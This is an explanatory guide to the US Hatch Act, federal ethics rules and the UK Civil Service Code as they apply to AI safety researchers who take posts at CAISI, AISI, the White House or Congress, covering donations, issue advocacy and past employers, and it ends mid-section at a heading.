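# The Hatch Act, federal ethics rules and the UK Civil Service Code: what AI safety advocates may say and do when they enter government

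## Which rules apply to which government posts

Laws and conduct codes in the United States and Britain limit public officials' political activity, outside interests and public statements. An AI safety researcher who posts on forums about the dangers of advanced AI and gives money to candidates for Congress may have to change what they do if they take a government post. What has to change depends mostly on the kind of post and on whether an activity concerns a party or candidate or only a policy. A career official, a professor on loan and a congressional fellow can attend the same meeting about a bill and be subject to quite different rules.

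The offer may well come from one of two government bodies that test advanced AI models for security flaws and dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was formed from an existing government taskforce in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and took its current name in February 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It was also announced in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and was renamed in June 2025. The two bodies sometimes test models together. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes a joint search for weaknesses in the two companies' systems. People who can do this work mostly learned it at AI companies, in universities or at non-profits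 that study AI risk, some of which also campaign, so an institute that hired nobody from such places would have few candidates.

### Three sets of rules

The Hatch Act, a 1939 US law that Congress has since amended, limits the partisan political activity of federal executive branch employees. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) says in its *Hatch Act Overview* that the law is meant to keep the administration of federal programmes nonpartisan, protect employees from political coercion at work, and ensure that they advance on merit. The Act therefore also protects a researcher who joins the government, for instance from a superior who wants help with a campaign.

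Federal ethics rules apply even to conduct that has nothing to do with parties or elections. They consist of criminal conflict-of-interest statutes and standards of conduct, and they are meant to stop officials from using public office to benefit themselves or people and organisations close to them. Under these rules, owning shares in an AI company can cause an official more trouble than donating to a senator.

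The UK Civil Service Code, which the government publishes under a 2010 Act, sets out duties of integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Impartiality, the broadest of these, requires civil servants to serve the government of the day and keep the confidence of ministers from whichever party governs next. An official who publicly attacks the government's AI policy can therefore breach the Code without mentioning a party.

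### Partisan activity and issue advocacy

*Political Activities of Federal Employees*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines "political activity" as activity directed at the success or failure of a political party, a candidate for partisan office or a partisan political group. This definition excludes issue advocacy, which means arguing for or against a policy or bill without supporting or opposing a party or candidate.

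In *OSC Issues Hatch Act Advisory Opinion to Address Federal Employees Discussions* (2023), the Office of Special Counsel said that an employee who supports or opposes a ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, and urges everyone to write to their senators and representatives about it, is not engaging in political activity. By the same reasoning, a CAISI scientist who asks friends to write to Congress in favour of licences for AI developers is advocating on an issue. If the scientist also tells them to vote out a senator who opposes licensing, that is political activity.

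The regulation's definition of a partisan political group includes any organisation that engages in partisan political activity, so an AI safety group that backs candidates probably qualifies, even if it backs some from each party. The regulation also protects activism on questions "not specifically identified with a political party". AI regulation fits that description because it has had sponsors from both parties (Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing framework together in 2023), though an issue can become more partisan.

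Calling something political activity or issue advocacy does not settle whether the researcher may do it. Federal employees may give money to a candidate, which is political activity, but the Hatch Act generally forbids them to ask other people for money. The Act does not restrict issue advocacy, but other limits apply. The regulation allows employees to take part in public affairs only in a way that does not compromise their own integrity or their agency's neutrality, and the ethics rules still govern the use of an official title or working hours.

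### Posts in the United States

A career employee works directly for an agency and stays when administrations change. The Hatch Act divides career employees into two tiers. Most may campaign for a candidate in their own time, within limits on fundraising, candidacy and the use of their position. "Further restricted" employees may not take an active part in partisan campaigns even off duty. They include employees of the agencies listed in the regulation, such as the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the National Security Council, and career members of the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the civil service, in any agency. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which is not on the list, so an ordinary CAISI scientist is in the less restricted tier. That scientist would become further restricted on moving to the National Security Agency or being promoted into the career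 Senior Executive Service.

Some career posts with influence on policy belong to Schedule Policy/Career, which carries weaker protection against dismissal. The ordinary Hatch Act rules apply to people in these posts, but these employees are more exposed to dismissal if a superior dislikes something the Act permits. The regulation does not cover independent contractors, and the Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act FAQs* exclude unpaid student interns.

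Political appointees carry out an administration's programme and normally leave with it. The regulation bars anyone from adding to its limits on career staff but allows extra restrictions on appointees, so a White House can hold its appointees to a stricter standard. Some appointees may also have more freedom than career staff. Staff on the payroll of the Executive Office of the President, and Senate-confirmed officials who set national policy, may engage in political activity on duty and in federal buildings if their responsibilities run beyond normal hours. Enforcement also differs. The Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act Advisory Opinion Rescinding Advisory Opinions* (2025) withdrew a 2024 policy of taking cases against White House commissioned officers to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which decides Hatch Act cases against most employees. Before 2024, the Office had reported such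 officers to the President.

An outside expert who advises for a few weeks a year may come in as a special government employee, serving no more than 130 days in a year. Section 734.601 of the regulation applies the Hatch Act to these employees only when they are on duty. Its example is a task force member without regular hours who runs for partisan office and campaigns on free days. An ordinary employee may not run for partisan office. A researcher with special status could ask friends for campaign donations on Saturday and advise an agency on Monday. Lighter conflict-of-interest rules also apply.

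The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets an agency borrow someone from a university, a state or local government or another eligible organisation, which remains the person's employer. A researcher whose payslip still comes from a university might assume that federal rules stay at a distance. They do not. Section 3374 in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* gives an agency two routes:

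- It can appoint the assignee, who then counts as a federal employee for nearly all purposes except retirement and insurance.
- It can take the assignee on detail, which leaves the person on the home payroll. The detailee still counts as an employee for chapter 73 of title 5, which contains the Hatch Act, and for the main conflict-of-interest statutes.

Congress wrote that section for state and local staff, and section 3372 of the U.S. Code extends the same terms to universities and "other organizations". The assignee is therefore subject to the Hatch Act both on and off duty, unlike a special government employee who may be doing much the same work.

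According to the Office of Personnel Management's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, an assignee must first have spent at least 90 days in a career position with the home organisation. The assignment lasts up to two years and can be extended for two more. Either side may end it at any time, and it must end at once if the assignee stops working for the home employer. Agencies should not offer assignees permanent jobs.

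The Hatch Act does not cover a fellow who works in a congressional office and is paid by an outside programme, because Congress is not an executive agency. It does still cover a federal employee whom an agency details to a congressional committee. The House's and Senate's own rules apply to fellows instead. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) requires paid fellows to follow the standards that bind House employees. The committee concedes that it technically cannot enforce House rules against people who are not employees, so it advises offices to obtain the fellow's agreement to follow them.

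Rule 41 in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual* requires anyone who works full time in a Senate office for more than 90 days in a year, and is not already a government employee, to agree in writing to follow the Senate Code of Official Conduct. The rule also forbids Senate staff, except a few aides whom a senator designates, to solicit or handle money for federal campaigns. A Senate fellow who is not covered by the Hatch Act's fundraising ban is therefore still subject to a similar one.

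### Posts in the United Kingdom

Most AISI staff are civil servants, bound by the Civil Service Code and the more detailed Civil Service Management Code. Under the Management Code, their freedom to take part in politics depends on their rank and duties. Public comment on government policy can be a problem even when it isn't partisan, so the American distinction between partisan and nonpartisan speech helps them less than it would at CAISI.

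A secondee works in the department while remaining employed by a company, university or charity. Britain has no statute equivalent to section 3374. Instead, the secondment agreement sets the rules, normally by requiring the secondee to follow the Civil Service Code for the duration, so the researcher should read the agreement before signing.

Ministers can also appoint someone directly to a non-statutory office, usually a short-term advisory role. These appointees come under the Code of Conduct for Board Members of Public Bodies, which requires them to declare financial and non-financial interests, and those of close family, that might conflict with their public duties or appear to. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had warned in the *Financial Times* in 2023 about a race to build "God-like AI", became chair of the AI Safety Institute by direct appointment, and his declaration is in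 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Registers of interest in DSIT* (2024).

| Post | Who pays | Main rules | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| US career employee | The agency | Hatch Act; federal ethics rules | OSC on political activity; the agency's ethics office on the rest |
| US political appointee | The agency or the White House | The same, plus any limits the administration adds | OSC; agency or White House ethics lawyers |
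| Special government employee | The agency, if the post is paid | Hatch Act on duty only; lighter ethics rules | OSC; the agency's ethics office |
| IPA assignee | The home employer, the agency or both | Hatch Act; federal ethics rules; the home employer's own rules | OSC; the agency's ethics office; the home employer |
| Congressional fellow | The fellowship or home employer | House or Senate ethics rules | House or Senate ethics committee |
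| UK civil servant | The department | Civil Service Code; Civil Service Management Code | Line manager or the department's personnel team |
| UK secondee | The home employer, often with repayment by the department | Secondment agreement, normally with the Civil Service Code | The department; the home employer |
| UK direct ministerial appointee | The department, if the post is paid | Code of Conduct for Board Members; terms of appointment | The department |

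Only the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) issues advisory opinions under the Hatch Act. According to OSC's *Request a Hatch Act Advisory Opinion*, people may ask about their own activity, either directly or through a lawyer.

### When someone outside government pays

IPA assignments and fellowships have drawn more political criticism than any other kind of post, because donors with views on AI policy can fund them. The best-documented case is that of Ben Buchanan, who ran a project on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, moved to the White House in 2021 and brought Buchanan in on an IPA assignment to work on AI policy. Buchanan helped design export controls on advanced chips while he was there.

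The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used a freedom of information request to show that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and that the federal government reimbursed it at the end of each month. CSET got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and has since become Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls.

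Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, had attacked such arrangements in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He wrote that it was reasonable to be concerned that AI fellows were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people". Buchanan told the *Examiner* that he had complied with every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used the Act to hire AI experts.

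The reimbursement meant that taxpayers, not the foundation, paid for Buchanan's White House work, which weakens the crudest version of the charge. Cruz could still make the narrower complaint that Buchanan had a job to return to at a centre that depended on one donor. The conflict-of-interest statute covers matters in which an assignee's own employer has a financial interest, but it does not automatically cover the interests of the employer's donor, let alone those of a company in which the donor has invested. Cruz was in effect objecting to the law's limits, while Buchanan was replying that he had complied with it, so both can be right. The *Examiner* itself acknowledged that ties to CSET do not show that donors dictated anyone's opinions.

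Outside money does pay for the work of congressional fellows. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that began in 2022 with Open Philanthropy's support, trains people with technical expertise and helps them find placements of one or two years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Horizon fellows were working for several of the senators who led on AI legislation. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that the arrangement was a conflict of interest and that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests.

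Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals", did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Politico found an August 2022 document that is in some tension with this. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also welcomed ideological diversity and asked for no particular worldview. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which fits Horizon's account better than a partisan reading. But the split is little evidence for or against Stretton's point, because a funder's interest in AI policy need not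 follow party lines.

Both articles attribute the congressional placements to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. That Act provides for assignments to "a Federal agency", while the House and Senate apply their own rules to fellows in congressional offices. Under the House manual, offices are not to give fellows duties that bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor, beyond what the fellow learns. In the manual's example, a scientist paid by a drug company may join a committee's staff but may not work on legislation that would directly benefit the company. The manual gives no example of a sponsor that promotes a cause and has no product to sell. If benefit includes seeing a favoured policy become law, a fellow whose sponsor wants AI regulation should not work on AI bills, which is roughly Stretton's position. If it means only money or business advantage, most of Horizon's placements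 look unobjectionable.

David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a more modest request for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". The Senate already requires some of this disclosure. The Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Guide for Administrators* (2021) instructs offices to file a report on each fellow with outside pay when the fellow starts, every quarter and when the fellow leaves. Rule 41 requires each report to identify who pays the fellow and how much. Horizon pays its own fellows, so their reports name Horizon rather than the foundations that fund it.

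## Before applying for a US post: donations, public statements and past employers

Researchers who apply for a post on the government's own payroll often have years of donations, forum posts and former employers in public view. The Hatch Act does not apply to what employees did before they joined. Someone who raised $50,000 for a Senate candidate in the spring can start at CAISI in the autumn without breaking the Act, provided the fundraising stops before the first day.

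### What officials may hold against an applicant

Section 2302 of title 5 of the U.S. Code forbids officials to choose or reject applicants for career posts because of their political affiliation. The Office of Special Counsel, which also investigates Hatch Act cases, investigates complaints about this. Applicants for political appointments have no such protection, so a White House may choose them for their loyalty or reject them for donating to an opponent.

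"Political affiliation" most naturally means affiliation with a party, so the ban gives less protection to an applicant rejected for having worked at Anthropic or for believing that AI could kill everyone. Another clause of section 2302 forbids discrimination over conduct that does not affect job performance, which might help. But an agency could argue that someone who has publicly attacked its approach to AI would be bad at carrying it out.

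In May 2025 the White House and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) added four essay questions to federal job applications. One asked how the applicant would help advance the president's executive orders, according to a complaint challenging the question by the legal group Democracy Forward (2025). *Trump's 'Merit Hiring Plan' Has a First Amendment Problem* (Ascher and Harris, 2025) called it a political loyalty test. On 11 September 2026 a federal judge found that the question probably violated the First Amendment and blocked it nationwide, according to the lead plaintiff, the federal employees' union AFGE (2026). OPM has since replaced the question and told agencies to ignore answers to the old one.

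### Schedule Policy/Career

Applicants for posts that influence policy should also check whether the post is in Schedule Policy/Career. President Trump created this category as Schedule F in 2020 and revived it under its new name in January 2025. An executive order of 3 June 2026, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (White House, 2026), placed the first posts in it. *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026) reports that the order moved about 8,000 employees, far fewer than the 50,000 the administration first estimated. About 97% of the positions are at or above GS-15, the highest grade on the general federal pay scale.

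The order still requires agencies to fill these posts on merit, not political affiliation. But OPM (2026) told agencies that people in the schedule are "at-will at all times", so the usual statutory procedures for dismissing a career employee do not apply to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) also notes that their notice and appeal rights differ from those of other civil servants. The ban on political discrimination still applies, but OPM has made the employing agency, rather than the Office of Special Counsel, responsible for enforcing it. An employee who suspects they were fired over an old donation must therefore complain to the agency that fired them.

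The White House argues that supervisors can hardly ever remove poor performers, and that an elected president needs to be able to. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress gave these employees their protections and the president cannot remove them by moving posts to a new schedule. In August 2026 the government asked the court to dismiss the case. The two sides were still filing arguments in late October, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. Until a court rules otherwise, applicants should treat the schedule as in force.

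Most people applying to CAISI will not be placed in Schedule Policy/Career. For NIST, the White House appendix lists only policy advisers, under four position numbers, and no scientists who test models. It also lists export policy analysts at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls on advanced chips. Scientific jobs can be included too. Bednar found epidemiologists and physicians from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on the list, and he expects more transfers. But an official quoted in FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* said there were no plans to move more job titles for now.

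An applicant can check whether the order has moved a post by asking for its exact title, office and position description number and comparing them with the appendix. OPM says the order has moved the post only if all three match an entry there.

### Donation records

Federal campaigns report donors to the Federal Election Commission, whose records anyone can search by name. Campaigns have to identify only people who give them more than $200, but ActBlue and WinRed, the platforms that handle most small online gifts to the two parties, report every donor. A search can therefore turn up a $25 gift from ten years ago.

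It is hard to establish how much such a record hurts an applicant, because no agency will announce that it turned someone down for an illegal reason. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, a 2025 post on the LessWrong forum, is the most detailed attempt. Its author, who works on the technical side of AI rather than in policy, talked to about seven policy people, some of whom reviewed the draft. The figures are the author's own estimates, based largely on other people's stories.

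The stories are about political appointments. In one, a $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier kept someone out of a fairly important post, and the author had heard many others like it. The author had heard none about civil service jobs, but still guesses that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes such a job about 20% harder to get under the Trump administration. If "harder" means that the chance of an offer falls by a fifth, a 10% chance would become 8%. The author doubts that anyone checks donations systematically, and expects more scrutiny for leadership posts. The most relevant evidence for a would-be CAISI scientist comes from a single trusted contact in the federal government, who said that donations had mostly not mattered for technical jobs.

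Small donations are the worst trade-off, because even one dollar puts the donor on record and does almost nothing for the candidate. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* advises people who would give less than $500 a year not to give at all. Another forum post suggested a cutoff of about $100, after its writer heard from several people in AI governance that colleagues had ruled themselves out of policy jobs by giving less than $10. Both numbers are guesses at how large a gift must be to do enough good to justify being on record, and no agency uses either as a threshold. Someone set on a policy career has reason to prefer the higher one.

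The LessWrong author thinks that giving to both parties does not make a donor look neutral. A past Democratic donor who wants a post under Republicans would need to have a good explanation for the change of heart, have never switched parties before, and have given about five times as much to Republicans as to Democrats.

If everyone who understands AI risk held back from donating, politicians who take up the subject would face well-funded opponents without their most likely donors. The author therefore asks only a minority to hold back, mainly people seriously pursuing policy careers and those who would fit unusually well in a Republican administration. The author sympathizes with the view that holding back is a little like giving in to blackmail, but doesn't pursue it. Officials who screen applicants for career posts by donation do get what they want if applicants stop giving to the other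 party. But a single applicant who gives anyway takes on all the career risk and barely affects the screening. Lawsuits like the one over the essay question are more likely to stop it.

### Scoring one researcher

The LessWrong post offers a quiz for people who are not already pursuing a policy career. It advises anyone who scores 11 or more not to give to Democrats, because they are too promising a candidate for a Republican administration. A hypothetical person taking the quiz might be a 34-year-old researcher who has a doctorate, spent three years at a large AI company and now works at an AI safety non-profit.

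| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Willing to work in the Trump administration | +3 |
| Could get a security clearance | +2 |
| Works professionally with people of any politics | +1 |
| US citizen | +1 |
| At least 30 years old | +1 |
| Doctorate | +1 |
| At least two years at a large AI company | +1 |
| Reliable, productive and good in confusing situations (one point each) | +3 |
| Publicly tied to AI safety | −1 |
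| Has worked at a strongly AI safety-affiliated organisation | −1 |
| **Total** | **11** |

The researcher then gives $2,000 to a Democratic candidate for the House and loses three points: one for giving to a Democrat at all, one for giving $1,000 or more, and one for giving in the last four years. That leaves 8. The recipient affects the score more than the amount does. A $25 gift to Kamala Harris in 2024 would lose four points, because the quiz deducts one for any gift to a Democrat, one for a recent gift, and two more for a gift to Clinton, Biden or Harris.

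The score shows roughly which factors the author and reviewers think matter, and how much. It does not measure anyone's chance of getting a job. The author calls the exercise "kind of silly", since some factors multiply instead of adding, and reports that some reviewers found the bar too high and others too low on the same items. US citizenship earns only one point, although most federal jobs require it. Our researcher's first donation lowers the score below 11, which makes a second look harmless because the first has already done most of the harm. It therefore makes sense to take the quiz before donating anything. A score of 8 does not rule someone out, and the author suggests that people with that score who are keen to work in the administration talk to a careers adviser.

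Most technical researchers will never take this kind of government post, which weakens the case for abstaining from donations. The author expects that between one and five people may need to fill very senior roles that require deep knowledge of AI risk, and finds it hard to imagine a need for more than 40 while the government is still being selective. Nearly everyone the author knew who got a good government role had first become established in policy circles, which takes six to twelve months. A researcher who forgoes a donation to keep a clean record gains very little without making those contacts.

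### The appeal for Alex Bores

On 20 October 2025, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, announced that he was running for Congress. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. In an appeal on the same forum that day, one writer asked readers to donate up to $7,000 each, the legal maximum for the primary and general elections combined, but warned that the donation would be public and might count against them in federal hiring. The writer thought that for most AI safety researchers who had not recently given to Democrats, donating $250 would not be worth the harm to their careers, but calculated that most technical researchers should still give a large sum. For people in AI governance, the writer considered the decision close.

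One reply called such worries paranoid and pointed to JD Vance, who had compared Donald Trump to Hitler before becoming his vice president. Others called this irresponsible advice for anyone seriously considering government, and one said that people in government had confirmed that the administration was checking whether applicants had supported Democrats. The first commenter partly conceded but still thought that people overestimate their chances of ever moving into government. That last point is a good one, but Vance is a poor guide because he was a prominent politician who had years to make up with Trump in public. An unknown applicant whose name turns up in a donor search may never get the chance to explain.

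Bores lost the primary in June 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, promised to pursue the same regulation of AI. The appeal had put Bores's chance of winning at about 20%, so his defeat does not show that it was bad advice. His donors, however, remain on record. Groups that favour AI safety spent $19 million on his behalf, against $8 million from their opponents. This spending does not fully answer the worry about abandoned candidates, because the race was exceptional and the LessWrong author reckons that money given directly to a campaign usually does more than five times as much good as outside spending.

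### Two appointments at CAISI

Donations may be a smaller obstacle than open ties to AI safety or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* suggests that such ties probably now hurt an applicant more than party does, and that this was probably true under President Biden as well.

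Paul Christiano's appointment gives that some support. He had helped develop the technique of training chatbots on human ratings, founded a non-profit that studies how to align AI with human intentions, and said publicly that AI might well end in catastrophe. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment to the AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) because they feared his ties to effective altruism would compromise its objectivity. The Commerce Department named him the institute's head of AI safety the following month anyway.

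Collin Burns lost the job of leading CAISI. He had researched how to supervise models more capable than their supervisors at OpenAI, and then worked at Anthropic. The Commerce Department chose him in April 2026, then picked Chris Fall, a scientist who had served in the first Trump administration, instead. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Washington Post reported that the reason was his ties to Anthropic. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* gives the same reason and says the administration pushed him out after four days, while Mitchell says he was still going through onboarding.

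The department's statement gives no reason for dropping Burns, so it does not contradict the Post. The timing also fits the Post's account, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk. But the department must have known where Burns had worked when it chose him, so his tie to Anthropic became disqualifying only when someone more powerful objected or the quarrel made it awkward. His case is better evidence about the danger of coming from a company in a fight with the administration than about AI safety views in general. Fall did not last long either, resigning after three months according to Axios' *Scoop*, though a Commerce official said his appointment was always meant to be temporary.

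### Choices before applying

Someone who hopes for a political appointment should not give to the other party. For a technical career post, there is little evidence that donating hurts an applicant's chances, and a researcher who strongly believes in a candidate can reasonably give a substantial sum and accept some risk. Giving $20 to several campaigns makes little sense for either applicant. Federal law forbids making a contribution in someone else's name, whatever the amount. Gifts to non-profits that work on AI policy generally don't appear in public records, but the donor should still answer truthfully if an official asks about them.

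Applicants should generally reread their old posts, correct any errors and prepare to explain the rest rather than delete them. Copies survive in archives and screenshots, and scrubbing an account just before applying looks worse than having once been rude about a senator. On application and security clearance forms, applicants should list every employer and affiliation the form asks for. Someone who worked at Anthropic, for example, should list it even if the company has become unpopular, because knowingly giving the government false information on such a form is a crime.

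The hiring agency's ethics office can tell applicants what they will have to give up or stay out of, but not whether an old donation will count against them. The best time to ask is after an offer arrives and before accepting it. The Office of Special Counsel can advise on political work that an applicant hopes to continue. If the ethics office requires a new official to sell shares in an AI company, the official can often defer the capital gains tax by applying for a certificate before the sale. An applicant who sells early to avoid the appearance of a conflict may lose that deferral.

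## Serving in a US post and leaving it

The Hatch Act applies to a researcher from the first day in a US post, but it permits most political activity. Under the U.S. Code's *Political activity authorized; prohibitions*, employees may express opinions on candidates, and they may work for parties and manage campaigns unless the law forbids a particular act. The U.S. Code's *Political participation* says that employees should be able to exercise such rights "without fear of penalty or reprisal".

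### What the Hatch Act forbids

Some bans apply at all hours, including weekends and holidays. An employee may not:

- ask for, accept or receive a political contribution, apart from a narrow exception for some union committees
- use official authority or influence to affect an election, for instance by adding a job title to an endorsement or asking a subordinate to volunteer
- run for partisan office, although nonpartisan races, such as those for many school boards, are open
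- encourage or discourage the political activity of anyone who has a grant, contract or licence application pending before the employee's office, or whom that office is investigating

The fundraising ban depends on who asks for the money. The Code of Federal Regulations lets an off-duty employee organise a mailing that appeals for donations and stuff the envelopes, but not sign the letter. The employee may speak at a fundraiser but may not ask for money in the speech. An employee may not host a fundraiser at home, but a spouse who doesn't work for the government may, and the employee can attend. These distinctions keep donors from having to say yes or no to an official.

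Other bans apply only at work. Employees may not engage in any political activity while on duty, in a building where federal employees do official work, while wearing official insignia or in a government vehicle. Employees are on duty when they are being paid and are not on leave, or when they represent the agency. A home is not a federal building, so for teleworkers the ban depends mainly on whether they are on duty. An employee eating lunch at an office desk may not engage in political activity even on an unpaid break.

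Further restricted employees, who include career senior executives and the staff of the main intelligence agencies, have less freedom off duty. They may donate, attend rallies as spectators and say publicly whom they support, but they may not act in concert with a party, a candidate or a partisan group. In the regulation's example, an employee may use her own money to print a thousand fliers praising a candidate and hand them out at a shopping mall, but she may not hand out the campaign's fliers.

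An ordinary CAISI researcher is not a "further restricted" employee under the Hatch Act, but would become one by moving to the National Security Agency. Some people who test AI models may well make that move, because an executive order of June 2026 gave the agency a large role in measuring the models' hacking abilities.

### A CAISI scientist in the 2026 midterms

Suppose that in October 2026 a CAISI scientist, a career employee below the senior executive rank, wanted to help a House candidate campaigning on AI safety.

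| What she wanted to do | Could she? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Give the candidate $500 | Yes, off duty and outside federal buildings | Employees may make political contributions |
| Share the candidate's fundraising link | No, at any hour | Ban on soliciting contributions |
| Endorse the candidate on a forum, at home in the evening | Yes | Employees may express political opinions off duty |
| Post the endorsement at noon while teleworking | Only on an unpaid break | Ban on political activity on duty |
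| Name her job in her profile | Yes, but not in the endorsement | Ban on using official authority |
| Volunteer for an AI super PAC | Yes, off duty, if she did not ask for or take money | Employees may take part in political groups |
| Praise a state AI bill | Yes, under the Hatch Act | Issue advocacy is not political activity |

The Office of Special Counsel's *Hatch Act Guidance on Social Media* (2018) applies the ban on political fundraising to liking or sharing a post that asks for money, even under an alias. Upvoting a forum post that asks for political donations is therefore probably a breach. If an employee's own endorsement ended with "donate here", she would have to cut that line.

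Her profile could name both her job and her party. But LinkedIn shows a user's headline beside most of their posts, so the Office says that someone whose headline includes an official title may not post partisan messages from that account. A forum username that includes "CAISI" would raise the same problem. The Office may also treat a personal account as official if it consists mostly of agency news and photographs of official events, and she could not endorse anyone from an official account, even off duty.

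A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate that spending with candidates. The regulation would even let her serve as vice-president of a political action committee and keep its accounts, as long as she did not personally solicit, accept or receive contributions. That might still be unwise, because AI companies and people close to them have funded groups on both sides of the argument over regulation, and CAISI tests those companies' models. A company that did badly in a test could easily complain that its tester spent her weekends campaigning against its allies.

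Naming a party does not automatically turn her praise for the state bill into political activity. The Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Announces Hatch Act Enforcement Decisions* (2024) describes a letter in which Miguel Cardona, then education secretary, told student borrowers that "Republican elected officials" were siding with special interests. The Office found no breach in the letter, which did not mention candidates, elections or voting. A scientist would still be safer criticising the opponents' arguments without naming their party, particularly in October.

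### Issue advocacy and the ethics rules

The federal standards of conduct (5 CFR part 2635) limit how she may praise the state bill. She may not use her title in a way that suggests the government endorses her view, as signing an opinion article "CAISI scientist" would. A biographical note may mention CAISI if it gives the job no more prominence than other significant details, such as her doctorate and previous work. In a scientific or professional journal, she may use her title with a prominent disclaimer that satisfies the agency.

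She also may not use non-public information to support her argument. She can cite published research to show that the bill's testing requirements are too weak, but not what she saw while testing a company's unreleased model. Disclosing a company's trade secrets without authority is a crime.

The standards also forbid her to take a fee for speaking or writing that relates to her official duties. This covers:

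- anything she has worked on in the past year
- any current or announced CAISI policy or programme
- invitations that she receives mainly because of her post
- invitations from organisations that her work could substantially affect

She could not charge a magazine for an essay on how CAISI tests models. She could probably charge for one on the history of neural networks, because employees may earn money from their general expertise. Writing about CAISI without pay avoids the ban on fees, but the limits on titles and information still apply.

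The Hatch Act allows a federal employee to raise money for an AI safety charity that stays out of elections, because this is not political fundraising. But the ethics rules forbid her to personally ask for donations from subordinates or from people whose employers do business with her agency. If she works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), for example, she could post a general appeal on a forum but should not message a friend at Anthropic to ask for money, because CAISI tests Anthropic's models.

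Section 205 of title 18, a criminal statute, forbids federal employees to act as anyone's agent, even without pay, before a federal agency or court in a matter in which the United States has a direct and substantial interest. An employee may not, for example, call the Commerce Department on a non-profit's behalf to argue against a chip company's export licence. Section 203 forbids taking pay for such representation. Neither statute stops employees from giving their senators their own opinions, and federal law protects employees' right to petition Congress.

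Section 1913 of the same title limits lobbying with public money and carries civil penalties. It covers attempts to influence state officials as well as Congress, with exceptions for official communications through proper channels. The Justice Department has long read the law as aimed at large publicity campaigns, so one email would be unlikely to lead to a case. She should still do her advocacy for the state bill in her own time and on her own laptop.

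### Unpublished test results

CAISI's reports on AI models are official statements, so the government decides whether to release them. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. When employees speak as citizens on matters of public concern, courts weigh their interest in speaking against the government's interest in running its services.

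This distinction began to matter in practice in June 2026. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports, including one in the *Wall Street Journal*, that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier AI models. The executive order issued a week before the *Journal*'s report had set up a classified process for assessing the models' hacking abilities and let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its reports on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe systems.

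A CAISI scientist who agrees with Budd may write on her own blog, outside working hours, that the government should publish more of its evaluations, but she may not post an unreleased evaluation there. Neither the Hatch Act nor the ethics rules forbid her from stating that opinion. However, whether the Constitution protects her for stating it is uncertain in any particular case, and managers who dislike the opinion might give the interesting work to someone else.

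If an unpublished result showed a substantial and specific danger to public safety, a federal employee could report it to her department's inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel. Whistleblower law protects such reports, including some that would be illegal to make to the press. She should have a lawyer review the facts before she goes to anyone else.

### Shares, former employers and outside pay

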